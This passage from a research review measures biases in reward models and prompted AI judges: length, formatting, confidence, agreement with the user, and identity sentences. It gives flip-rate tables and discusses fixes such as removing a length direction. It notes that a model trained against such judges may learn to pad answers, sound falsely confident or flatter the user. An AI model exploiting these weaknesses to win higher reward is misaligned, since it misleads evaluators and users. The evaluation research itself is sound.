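P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·ΔL + c·ΔQ)))

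Here a measures any preference for the answer in A's position, b the length bias, and c the effect of quality. If b is 0.4 per 100 words and a is zero, the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when they differ by 100 words. For a reward model, the regression can use the difference between the two scores instead of the verdict. The main weakness is that the ratings used for ΔQ may miss part of what makes the longer answers better, in which case the regression attributes that part to length. A simpler version keeps only the pairs that people rated as ties, where ΔQ should be close to zero, and counts how often the judge picks the longer answer.

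AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a prompted judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. In 2024 it added a statistical adjustment for length. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as the reference model's. This made it harder for a model to rank higher by writing longer answers. However, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues point out in *One Bias After Another* (2026) that AlpacaEval learns the adjustment from all examples together, so it may not hold for an individual prompt.

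The most direct test of length bias is to lengthen an answer without changing its substance. However, rewriting rarely changes length alone. The extra text may help or bore a reader, and a language model doing the rewriting may introduce mistakes.

### Reward models on long and short maths solutions

Early work on reward models, such as *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024), documented a link between length and reward. Developers responded with length penalties and with training data selected to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested whether the bias persists in five reward models. Three come from Skywork's second generation, including the 8-billion-parameter model that ranked first in the RewardBench 2 table. The other two are Malik and colleagues' Llama-based model and an older model built on DeBERTa, a language model that predates today's chat models.

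The team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 100 times. For each problem they picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then had the same model make the correct solution two to three times longer without changing the answer, which brought the average to 477 words. Each reward model had to rank the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the original version and then with the longer one. A reward model with no length bias would do equally well on both.

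| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B (Malik and colleagues) | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

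The DeBERTa model does no better than chance when the solutions are of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long text, not skill at maths. The four newer models are biased towards short text. On at least a quarter of the problems, Malik and colleagues' model scores the incorrect solution below the concise correct solution but above a longer version of that correct solution.

Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. They think the selected training data taught the newer models to penalise length instead of ignoring it. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same model trained with and without such data. The 8-billion-parameter model that rewrote the solutions to be more verbose may also have introduced errors, in which case ranking some of them lower was correct.

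The newer models' length bias looks quite different when measured by correlation. The within-prompt figures are based on 64 answers to each prompt, all written by a small Llama model.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
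| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

In the pooled column, all five models appear to favour long answers. On maths problems, however, the four newer models have within-prompt correlations close to zero, and they penalise the verbose rewritten solutions. These results are compatible. Ordinary attempts at a maths problem may not differ enough in length for the penalty to show, whereas the rewritten solutions are 2.8 times as long as the originals.

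Even a small within-prompt correlation between score and length can matter in best-of-N selection. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 64 scores averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. With DeBERTa's correlation of 0.17 on AlpacaEval, the selected answer would be about 0.4 standard deviations longer than the average answer.

### Removing the length direction

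The last column of the GSM8K table shows what remains of the bias after a correction that requires no retraining. A reward model's internal state at the last token is a long list of numbers, h. In the simplest design, the final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Fein and colleagues average h over the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over the concise correct ones, and rescale the difference to have size 1. The result, p, is the direction in which the state tends to move as a solution gets longer. They then subtract the part of each answer's state that lies along p,

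h_new = h − (p·h)p

and calculate the score from h_new with the original weights.

Suppose the state had only two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, with weights of 2 and −0.5. A long correct answer with state (1, 3) scores 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. A short wrong answer with state (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.75 and wins. Removing the length direction sets the second number to zero in both states, so the scores become 2 and 1 and the correct answer wins. If the weight on length were +0.5, the same step would lower the long answer's score more than the short one's, so the method can correct a bias either for or against length.

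On GSM8K, the correction removes most of the gap for every model except Skywork-Llama-8B. Accuracy on the concise solutions barely changes for the four newer models, so the direction doesn't seem to contain much information about correctness. After the correction, DeBERTa scores about 46% on both versions, which means it cannot distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

Fein and colleagues then applied the direction they had found on GSM8K to RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's pooled correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07, but those of the newer models rose slightly, from 0.37 to 0.44 for Malik and colleagues' model. They expected the rise because the correction raises the scores of long answers that these models had undervalued. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, within the 5-point loss they allowed. That limit is lenient, since only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

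For best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval, they built a new direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 prompts. On 512 other prompts, removing this direction reduced the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04 on average across the five models, ignoring signs. In length-controlled comparisons, the answers chosen with this correction beat those chosen without it 51% to 54% of the time for four models. For Malik and colleagues' model, the rate was only 46%, meaning the correction made its choices worse, although its correlation moved from −0.06 to −0.01. Perhaps the long and short answers used to build the direction also differed in quality, so removing it discarded something useful.

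On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the selected solutions increased from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

Fein and colleagues also tested a 2025 method by Huang et al. (not the Huang et al. who wrote Long-form RewardBench), which fits one length correction across all prompts. On the AlpacaEval answers, the correction would look successful to a developer who checked only the pooled correlation, which fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On GSM8K, the correction lowered the accuracy of the selected solutions to 61.2%.

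### Prompted judges compared with human raters

Mikhailov and colleagues had twelve prompted judges assess the PRIMEAPE pairs in both orders for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, 4.7 percentage points more often than people did. The difference was largest for GPT-4o-mini (11.3 points) and Llama 3.3 70B (9.9), and smaller for GPT-5 (3.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.8). For overall quality, the difference grew from 0.2 points when the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues note that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers also have different content.

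Two of the smallest judges, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, chose the longer answer about 2 percentage points less often than people did. This is poor evidence that they are less biased towards long answers. Both often failed to return a usable verdict, and Qwen2.5-7B picked the same position in both orders on 49% of the comparisons with two usable verdicts. Such a comparison counts once for the longer answer and once for the shorter, which pulls the judge's rate towards 50%. Since people chose the longer answer 60% of the time, a judge that picked at random would choose it 10 points less often. Without the three judges that most often returned unusable verdicts, the average difference from people rises from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

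The pairs that people rated as ties give a cleaner comparison. When a judge named a winner in one of these pairs, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The expected share would be 50% if length and the features that come with it had no effect. The share was between 66% and 70% for every criterion, including safety, where length has no obvious bearing on the verdict. It varied more by language, from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish. Some of the longer answers may have been slightly better, since only one annotator labelled each pair before another person reviewed the work, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

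Judges that listen to recorded answers also favor longer ones. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested them on pairs that people had rated as ties and whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens, and every model preferred the longer answer. Despite this bias, GPT-4o-Audio ranked the competing systems much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, and no system gained more than others from the preference for length.

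*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested prompted judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With so few pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so GPT-4o and Claude may well be neutral. They don't simply prefer short answers, because on another 25 pairs, in which the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The score measures bias only if the added text is of no use to a reader.

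One recent result seems to contradict these findings. *Reliability without Validity* reports the correlation between difference in length and verdict for 21 prompted judges on MT-Bench. All the values are below 0.011, and the paper concludes that length bias is now small. For the three judges that all three studies tested, the measurements disagree:

| Judge | Correlation on MT-Bench | Preference for longer answers compared with people, PRIMEAPE | Bias score on expanded answers, Soumik |
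|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +9.9 points | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +2.8 points | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | +6.6 points | −0.12 |

Llama has the lowest correlation of the three but the strongest bias on both of the other measures. The MT-Bench correlations do not control for quality, and they are surprisingly small. Over 2,391 comparisons, a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. One possible cause of the small correlations is a failure to swap the lengths along with the answers when combining the two orders, which would cancel out a real effect. These figures are therefore weak evidence that prompted judges have overcome length bias.

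Claude favours the longer of two independently written answers more than people do, but not an expanded version of the same answer. This is what one would expect if it gives extra credit for content and none for padding. Gemini shows the reverse pattern, which is harder to explain and might disappear with more than 50 pairs.

### Whether the two kinds of judge differ

The recent reward models penalise length in the rewriting test, while most prompted judges favour it, but this contrast may come from the subject of the questions rather than the kind of judge. Fein and colleagues lengthened maths solutions, whereas the evidence on prompted judges comes mostly from general questions. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, three of the four newer reward models also gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers. Giving the verbose GSM8K solutions to prompted judges and Soumik's expanded answers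 to reward models could test this explanation.

The size of the bias is also hard to compare, because the studies' figures can't be converted into one another. Fein and colleagues measure how often a longer correct solution still beats a wrong one, Soumik measures the choice between two versions of the same answer, and Mikhailov and colleagues measure the difference from human raters.

Length bias varies widely among both reward models and prompted judges. Lengthening the correct solution changes a reward model's accuracy by −25 to +34 points, depending on the model, and prompted judges' bias scores range from −0.12 to +0.44. Training probably determines much of the variation among reward models. The three Skywork models share a training process but start from different language models, and all three lose 7 to 14 points on verbose solutions.

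The length bias of a single prompted judge can also change direction between settings. In Spanish, GPT-5 chose the longer answer 12.4 points more often than people did, but in English it did so 4.4 points less often. Language may not be the cause, because the English part of PRIMEAPE has different tasks and its answers come from older models. A length correction fitted to GPT-5's Spanish verdicts would still make its English ones worse.

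## Testing the pull of formatting, tone and agreement with the user

Judges can also favour an answer because it looks tidy, sounds confident, cites a source or agrees with the user. As with length, a correlation between these features and a judge's verdicts is weak evidence of bias, because good answers often have them too. Researchers therefore add one such feature to the worse answer in a pair, without making that answer better, and count how often the verdict changes.

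Zhou and colleagues, whose 2026 paper distinguishes biases from judgment errors, tested both kinds of judge this way. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases.

### How JudgeBiasBench adds a misleading feature

For each bias, the team drew 500 answer pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people had marked the better answer. Seven of the biases concern style: length, citations, formatting, confidence, agreement with the user, emotional tone and needless detail, such as extra decimal places. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one or toning it down. In the paper's running example, the correct answer is just "0.9 > 0.11". The wrong answer claims the opposite and either opens with "Undoubtedly" or cites an invented reference work.

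The tests for the remaining five biases don't require rewriting the answers. For gender and race, the team put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" at the start of the better answer. They also told the judge that most people prefer the worse answer, put the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two answers so that the second looks like a correction of the first, and swapped the order of the answers. These last three tests don't apply to reward models, so the team tested reward models on only nine biases.

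Rewriting can accidentally make the worse answer better. To catch such cases, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the altered pairs for those nine biases and dropped every pair where its verdict differed from the original human label. This left between 291 and 397 of the 500 pairs for each bias.

The benchmark's main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (verdicts that were right and turned wrong) / (verdicts that were right)

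Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs before the change. Afterwards, 20 of those 80 verdicts have become wrong, and 5 of the 20 verdicts that were wrong at first have become right. The flip rate is 20/80, or 25%, although accuracy has fallen by only 15 points, from 80% to 65%. The flip rate counts only pairs that the judge got right at first, so it leaves out the five recoveries.

### Flip rates by feature

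The table gives flip rates in percent for five prompted judges and three reward models. "Malik RM" is Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward model, the one that penalised long maths solutions most.

| Feature | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Skywork V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Skywork V2 (Llama 8B) | Malik RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | Prompted | Scalar | Scalar | Scalar |
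| Length | 11.2 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 38.2 |
| Citation | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Formatting | 22.1 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 20.4 | 35.2 |
| Confidence | 5.9 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| Agreement with user | 8.1 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 26.9 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 19.8 |
| Emotional tone | 5.5 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
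| Needless detail | 1.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 18.9 |
| Gender | 10.3 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 15.2 | 32.5 |
| Race | 12.7 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 18.0 | 21.1 | 39.3 |
| **Mean of these nine** | 9.0 | 9.6 | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.7 | 11.9 | 12.0 | 24.4 |
| Claimed majority | 19.5 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 21.7 | – | – | – |
| "Wait" phrase | 11.9 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 7.1 | – | – | – |
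| Order of answers | 9.6 | 25.4 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 45.8 | – | – | – |

The closest comparison is between Qwen3-8B as a prompted judge and the reward model that Skywork built on the same model. The average flip rate is 12% for the reward model and 22% for the judge. Most of that difference comes from length (12.5% for the reward model and 41% for the judge), agreement with the user, race and confidence. Both have a flip rate of 22% on formatting, and their difference on gender is within the margin of error, which is around 5 points for most of these figures.

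Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Malik and colleagues' reward model averages 24%, worse than the plain Qwen3-8B. Skywork's older reward model averages 21%, while the newer one, built on a Llama model of the same size, averages 12%. Between the two, the flip rate on formatting fell from 47% to 20%. Zhou and colleagues credit the newer model's larger and better-filtered training data. That explanation fits the comparison, but Skywork may have changed other things too.

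Prompted judges vary just as much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 average under 10%, lower than any reward model in the study, and GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 35%. The four fine-tuned judges average between 28% and 51%, even though their developers trained them specifically to grade.

The paper's published averages give a slightly different ranking because they cover twelve biases for prompted judges and nine for reward models. Kimi K2's published average is 12.4%, worse than the 11.4% of both new Skywork models. But on the nine shared biases, it does better than they do, at 9.6% against 12%. Answer order and the majority claim, which reward models never face, raise Kimi's published average. Those weaknesses matter to anyone who uses Kimi as a judge, but they don't belong in a comparison of how strongly the same features affect prompted judges and reward models.

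### What else can change a verdict

Some verdicts would flip after any rewording, even one that added no misleading feature. Zhou and colleagues' results give an idea of how many. Their reward model, trained on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, had an accuracy of 77.0% before the misleading features were added and 56.9% afterwards, with a flip rate of 33.3% among the verdicts that were right at first. Out of 100 verdicts, about 26 went from right to wrong and 5 or 6 went from wrong to right. A pull towards the misleading features can't explain the changes from wrong to right, since it works in the opposite direction.

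Those recoveries are about a quarter of the verdicts that were wrong at first. If rewording overturned correct verdicts just as easily, it would account for 18 of the 26 flips. The real number is probably lower, but unlikely to be zero, because a judge's correct verdicts tend to be harder to overturn than its wrong ones. For prompted judges, random sampling causes further flips. Rewording each pair without adding any feature would show how many flips to subtract, but JudgeBiasBench has no such control.

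The filter probably makes the flip rates too low, particularly for prompted judges with biases similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, because it removed the pairs that misled Gemini. Gemini confirmed the human label on 79% of the pairs with an emotional tone, but only 61% of those with added formatting and 59% of those with a sentence about race. The pairs come from the same dataset, so formatting and identity probably caused some of this gap by swaying Gemini's judgments.

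A low flip rate can also hide a bias in the opposite direction. In the style tests, the worse answer always has the feature being tested, so a judge that penalises long answers or citations looks robust. Skywork's reward model on Qwen3-8B is probably an example. Its flip rate on length is only 12.5%, but its accuracy fell by 14 points when Fein and colleagues made correct maths solutions longer.

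The same doubt applies to the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, training judges on bad answers that display the misleading features. This lowered the flip rate of the reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B from 33.3% to 12.2%. But the retrained model was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and 80.5% of the altered ones, and a judge that ignored the features should score about the same on both. The higher score on altered pairs suggests that the model now treats headings or a confident tone as signs of a bad answer, so it may mark down good answers that have them. Part of the difference could also come from the filter, which selected altered pairs with a clear winner.

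### Formatting and detail

An older benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tests whether length and formatting can outweigh correctness. It contains right and wrong answers to about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, maths, code and safety. GPT-4o turned each answer into three versions: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

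In three of the nine comparisons, both answers have the same style. In three "easy" ones, the right answer is more elaborate, and in three "hard" ones, the wrong answer is. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on content should do well on all nine, while one that relies on length or Markdown does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

Suppose a reward model scores a right answer 1 point higher than a wrong one in the same style, and adds 0.8 points for each step towards a more elaborate style. If the wrong answer is one step more elaborate, the right answer still wins by 0.2 points. If the wrong answer is two steps more elaborate, the right answer loses by 0.6 points. Accuracy on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, therefore depends on how large the style bonus is compared with the reward for being correct.

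Some reward models in 2024 gave a large bonus for style. Skywork's first-generation model, then among the best, got only 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, which is below chance. Its average over all nine was 70.1%, which implies about 82% on the others. Another reward model scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48 points. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and adding a vague closing phrase to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

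RM-Bench doesn't fully separate formatting from length. GPT-4o was told to remove the Markdown without changing the content, but the maths answers still shrank from 720 tokens to about 500. In some of the hard comparisons, the right answer to a general question is a 40-token summary, and a reader might reasonably want more.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested individual kinds of formatting. An unbiased judge should prefer the formatted answer in about half of the pairs. GPT-4 strongly favoured every kind, including bold type, lists, emojis and exclamation marks. The reward model FsfairX favoured all of them except emojis and exclamation marks, and its training data showed the same preferences. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of an answer separately, was less biased overall but still strongly favoured bold type.

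The same study also tested a version of FsfairX that another team had retrained on data meant to counter several known biases, though not formatting. The retrained model still favoured bold type and lists, and its preference for lists was stronger than before. Training against some biases can evidently leave others unchanged or make them worse.

These two studies date from 2024, but JudgeBiasBench suggests the problem persists. The best reward models in the table flip about 20% of their correct verdicts when the worse answer has better formatting, far more than when it has a citation or a confident tone. Both the human graders and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the other answer better in these pairs, although some of the flips may be reasonable because headings and lists make a long answer easier to use.

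### Hedging and agreeing with the user

A preference for confident answers matters because a model that learns from such a judge may stop admitting doubt. Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on questions from four sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and maths. Each answer came in two forms, "The answer is ..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". They argue that a capable judge should rank the four combinations in this order:

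correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, which breaks the last part of this rule. They often broke the middle part too. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong ones were not, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

On JudgeBiasBench, the two newer Skywork models have flip rates of only 6% to 7% for confidence. Both were among the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, and the length of the answers may explain the difference in results. A hedge makes up most of a one-sentence answer, so a reward model has little else to judge by unless it knows the fact. A full-length answer has much more content besides its tone that can affect the score.

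The team reduced the bias against hedging with the method they had used for length. After the correction, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and preferred hedged answers where they had not.

A related experiment shows the risk of correcting too much. The team labeled correct answers as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether each model preferred higher confidence on the questions it could answer. In Skywork's model on Qwen3-8B, the correction raised the correlation between the preferred label and the model's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork's Llama-based model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and only a half-strength correction avoided that loss. That model's preference for confidence evidently contained information about which questions it could answer.

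The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues tested it with user messages that suggest an answer. They kept only questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion, so failure to recognize the correct answer could not explain its agreement with the user.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
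|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen3-8B) | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork (Qwen3-0.6B) | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Malik RM | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal judge would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. Malik and colleagues' model nearly always accepts a correct suggestion, but it also drops its own correct ranking for the user's wrong answer more than half the time. DeBERTa follows the user about equally often whether the user is right or wrong.

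The last column also shows that rankings can change for reasons other than agreement with the user. Skywork's Llama-based model had ranked the correct answer first on all these questions, but it moved away from that answer 11% of the time after the user suggested it. Adding any remark to the prompt seems to change some rankings, which probably accounts for a small part of the middle column as well.

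Attempts to remove a direction for agreement reduced faulty agreement only by making something else worse, such as agreement with users who were right. This makes sense because a good answer often agrees with the user. A judge has to check whether the user is right, since a fixed deduction for agreement is the same either way.

No matching test exists for prompted judges, but JudgeBiasBench has a milder version in which the worse answer agrees with or flatters the user. The reward models rank in the same order as before. Skywork's Qwen3-8B model flips 10.5% of its verdicts, and Malik and colleagues' model flips 19.8%. The prompted judges range from 8% for Claude to 27% for Qwen3-8B.

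### Prompted judges of 2026

All the prompted judges in JudgeBiasBench now have successors. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five newer judges in October 2026. They used questions and cues from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases, but fixed two of the weaknesses described above. They sent every original prompt twice to measure how many verdicts change without any cue. They also added citations, emotional tone and identity notes to the better answer as well as the worse one, so that the test would show a penalty for these cues as clearly as a preference for them.

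The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, in percent.

| Cue | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, either answer | 40 | 29 | 31 | 36 | 35 |
| Invented citation, worse answer | 36 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 23 |
| Invented citation, better answer | 32 | 36 | 40 | 39 | 37 |
| Claimed majority for worse answer | 3 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 12 |
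| Identity note | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Neutral note | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| No cue, same prompt again | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The last row applies to all the tests except emotional tone. That test used maths and science questions, and repeating the prompt changed no more than 3% of verdicts on them.

Telling these judges that a majority prefers one answer has little effect. It changes at most about 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those that change when the judge is rerun, compared with around 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Emotional tone and citations still have a strong effect, and they sway the newer judges no less than the two 2024 judges in the same study.

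For four of the five judges, a citation changes far more verdicts when it is on the better answer, as one would expect if the judges distrust the citation. If they do, JudgeBiasBench may have missed an effect of citations. Its flip rates for them are low, between 3% and 13% for its stronger prompted judges, but perhaps only because the citation was on the worse answer, where distrust wouldn't make a correct verdict wrong.

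The judges may be right to distrust the citations, which are invented and sometimes implausible, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation about a bird leaving its nest. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real sources could show whether the judges are biased or sensible.

The tone results also call for caution. In the maths and science pairs, both answers are correct and the worse one is merely less clear, so rewriting the better answer in an angry or tearful tone may make it the worse of the two. The item accounts for 90% of the variation in whether a judge changes its verdict after a tone rewrite, with some rewrites overturning nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. Either those items are hard for all judges, or the rewriting changed more than the tone.

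### Sentences about gender and race

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than prompted judges to gender and race bias, but their table supports this only for some reward models. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based model flips 33% of its correct verdicts for gender and 39% for race. The two newer Skywork models flip 15% to 21%, which is more than Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek-R1 but no more than o4-mini and Qwen3-8B.

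Also, not every such flip is clearly unfair. If an AI system begins an answer about decimals with "I am black", the statement is irrelevant and, taken literally, false. A judge could deduct a little for that without treating any group worse than another, and a small deduction is enough to reverse the ranking when two answers are close in quality.

Lukassen and colleagues tested this by adding an equally irrelevant note that names no such group, "software engineer". It changed as many verdicts as notes about being Black, female, Muslim, homosexual, HIV-positive or a refugee. For these five prompted judges, then, the effect comes from having a note at all, and is hardly larger than the effect of repeating the prompt.

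The team did not test reward models, so that result can't be extended to such models. The team's notes also stood outside the answers, while Zhou and colleagues' sentences were part of them. In JudgeBiasBench, a reward model that Malik and colleagues built on Tulu 3, a further-trained version of Llama, flips 55% of its correct verdicts in the race test and 34% in the gender test. That 21-point gap is hard to explain by irrelevance alone, because both kinds of sentence are equally out of place. The two tests use different pairs, but the gap is too large to be chance. Running the software-engineer sentence through that model would be an easy and informative test.

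Passing these tests would not prove that a judge is fair. Lukassen and colleagues note that people rarely state their identity in a separate sentence. It shows in names, dialect and subject matter, which none of these tests cover.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

All the tests so far look for biases chosen in advance. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate the search for others in prompted judges. It starts with a list of known biases, which a larger chat model, Qwen2.5-72B, uses to rewrite the worse answers in a set of pairs. The judge under test grades the new pairs and explains its verdicts. When it is wrong, it has to explain its reasoning at greater length, and the larger model looks for new biases in these longer explanations. *BIASSCOPE* then tests each candidate bias on JudgeBench by rewriting the worse answers to fit it. If this raises the judge's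 error rate, the bias joins the list and the cycle starts again.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text word for word. The rewritten answers raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average, and by 11.1 points in maths.

A candidate bias passes if it raises the judge's error rate by any amount, so some will pass by chance and inflate the count. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge with the most biases (48), had a starting error rate of 48.6%, which is close to guessing. A judge that guesses has few stable preferences to discover, so many of those 48 biases may be chance results.

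Length also complicates the results. On a separate set of pairs, rewriting raised the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%, which removed 18.5 of the 21.5 added percentage points. Either length accounted for most of the effect, or the cuts also removed the text that carried the other features. Lai and colleagues nonetheless conclude that length is not the main cause, because some of the increase remains.

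The team also used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from ten biased variants of each JudgeBench pair. GPT-4o got 74.7% of its 1,178 pairs wrong, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, a model from ByteDance, got 20.4% wrong. The benchmark contains only pairs that another chat model, Qwen3-32B, had already misjudged in both orders, so these error rates don't estimate how often bias misleads a judge in normal use. They do show that models share such weaknesses, because the ten biases came from the search on Qwen2.5-1.5B and still misled much larger models from other developers. It is not known whether the biases would also mislead a reward model.

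### Reasoning before the verdict

Zhou and colleagues' table only weakly supports their claim that judges with strong reasoning abilities are less biased. Kimi K2, which does not reason at length, has about the same average flip rate over all twelve biases as the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and a lower rate than either on the nine biases shared with reward models. These models also differ in many other ways, so differences in their flip rates may not come from reasoning.

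*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by using a single model. It tested Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on and off and measured how often a cue changed the verdict.

| Cue | Verdicts changed, no reasoning | Verdicts changed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer wrong answer | 26.1% | 16.5% |
| Claimed majority | 13.5% | 8.2% |
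| Demographic note | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Irrelevant remark | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Well-known name for an answer's author | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Judges change fewer verdicts in response to every cue when they use reasoning. The irrelevant remark, for instance that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, gives no reason to prefer either answer, so it can serve as a rough baseline. The claimed majority changes 2.6 points more verdicts than that remark without reasoning, and 2.0 points more with it. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from steadier verdicts in general rather than from specific resistance to majority opinion. The baseline doesn't apply to the length test, which used a different set of questions.

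Reasoning probably helps most when the cue is separate from the answer, because the judge can then identify the cue and ignore it. In one of Lukassen and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes that popularity is not a measure of accuracy and picks the better answer. The team also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without a written explanation. Two of these, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 in response to a claimed majority, after subtracting the changes that occurred through repetition alone. The original Qwen3.8-27B, which explains its verdicts, changed 6. The missing explanation is one possible reason for the difference, but the additional training and the different request format could also be responsible.

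A feature that is part of the answer itself, such as its tone, is harder for a judge to ignore. GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned briefly before each verdict in these tests, was the judge least affected by a claimed majority and most affected by emotional tone.

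## Testing the effect of order, wording and repeated runs

The tests so far added material that a careful grader would ignore, either to an answer or to the judge's input. A verdict can also change when the tester only swaps the order of the answers, rewords the same content, or runs the judge again.

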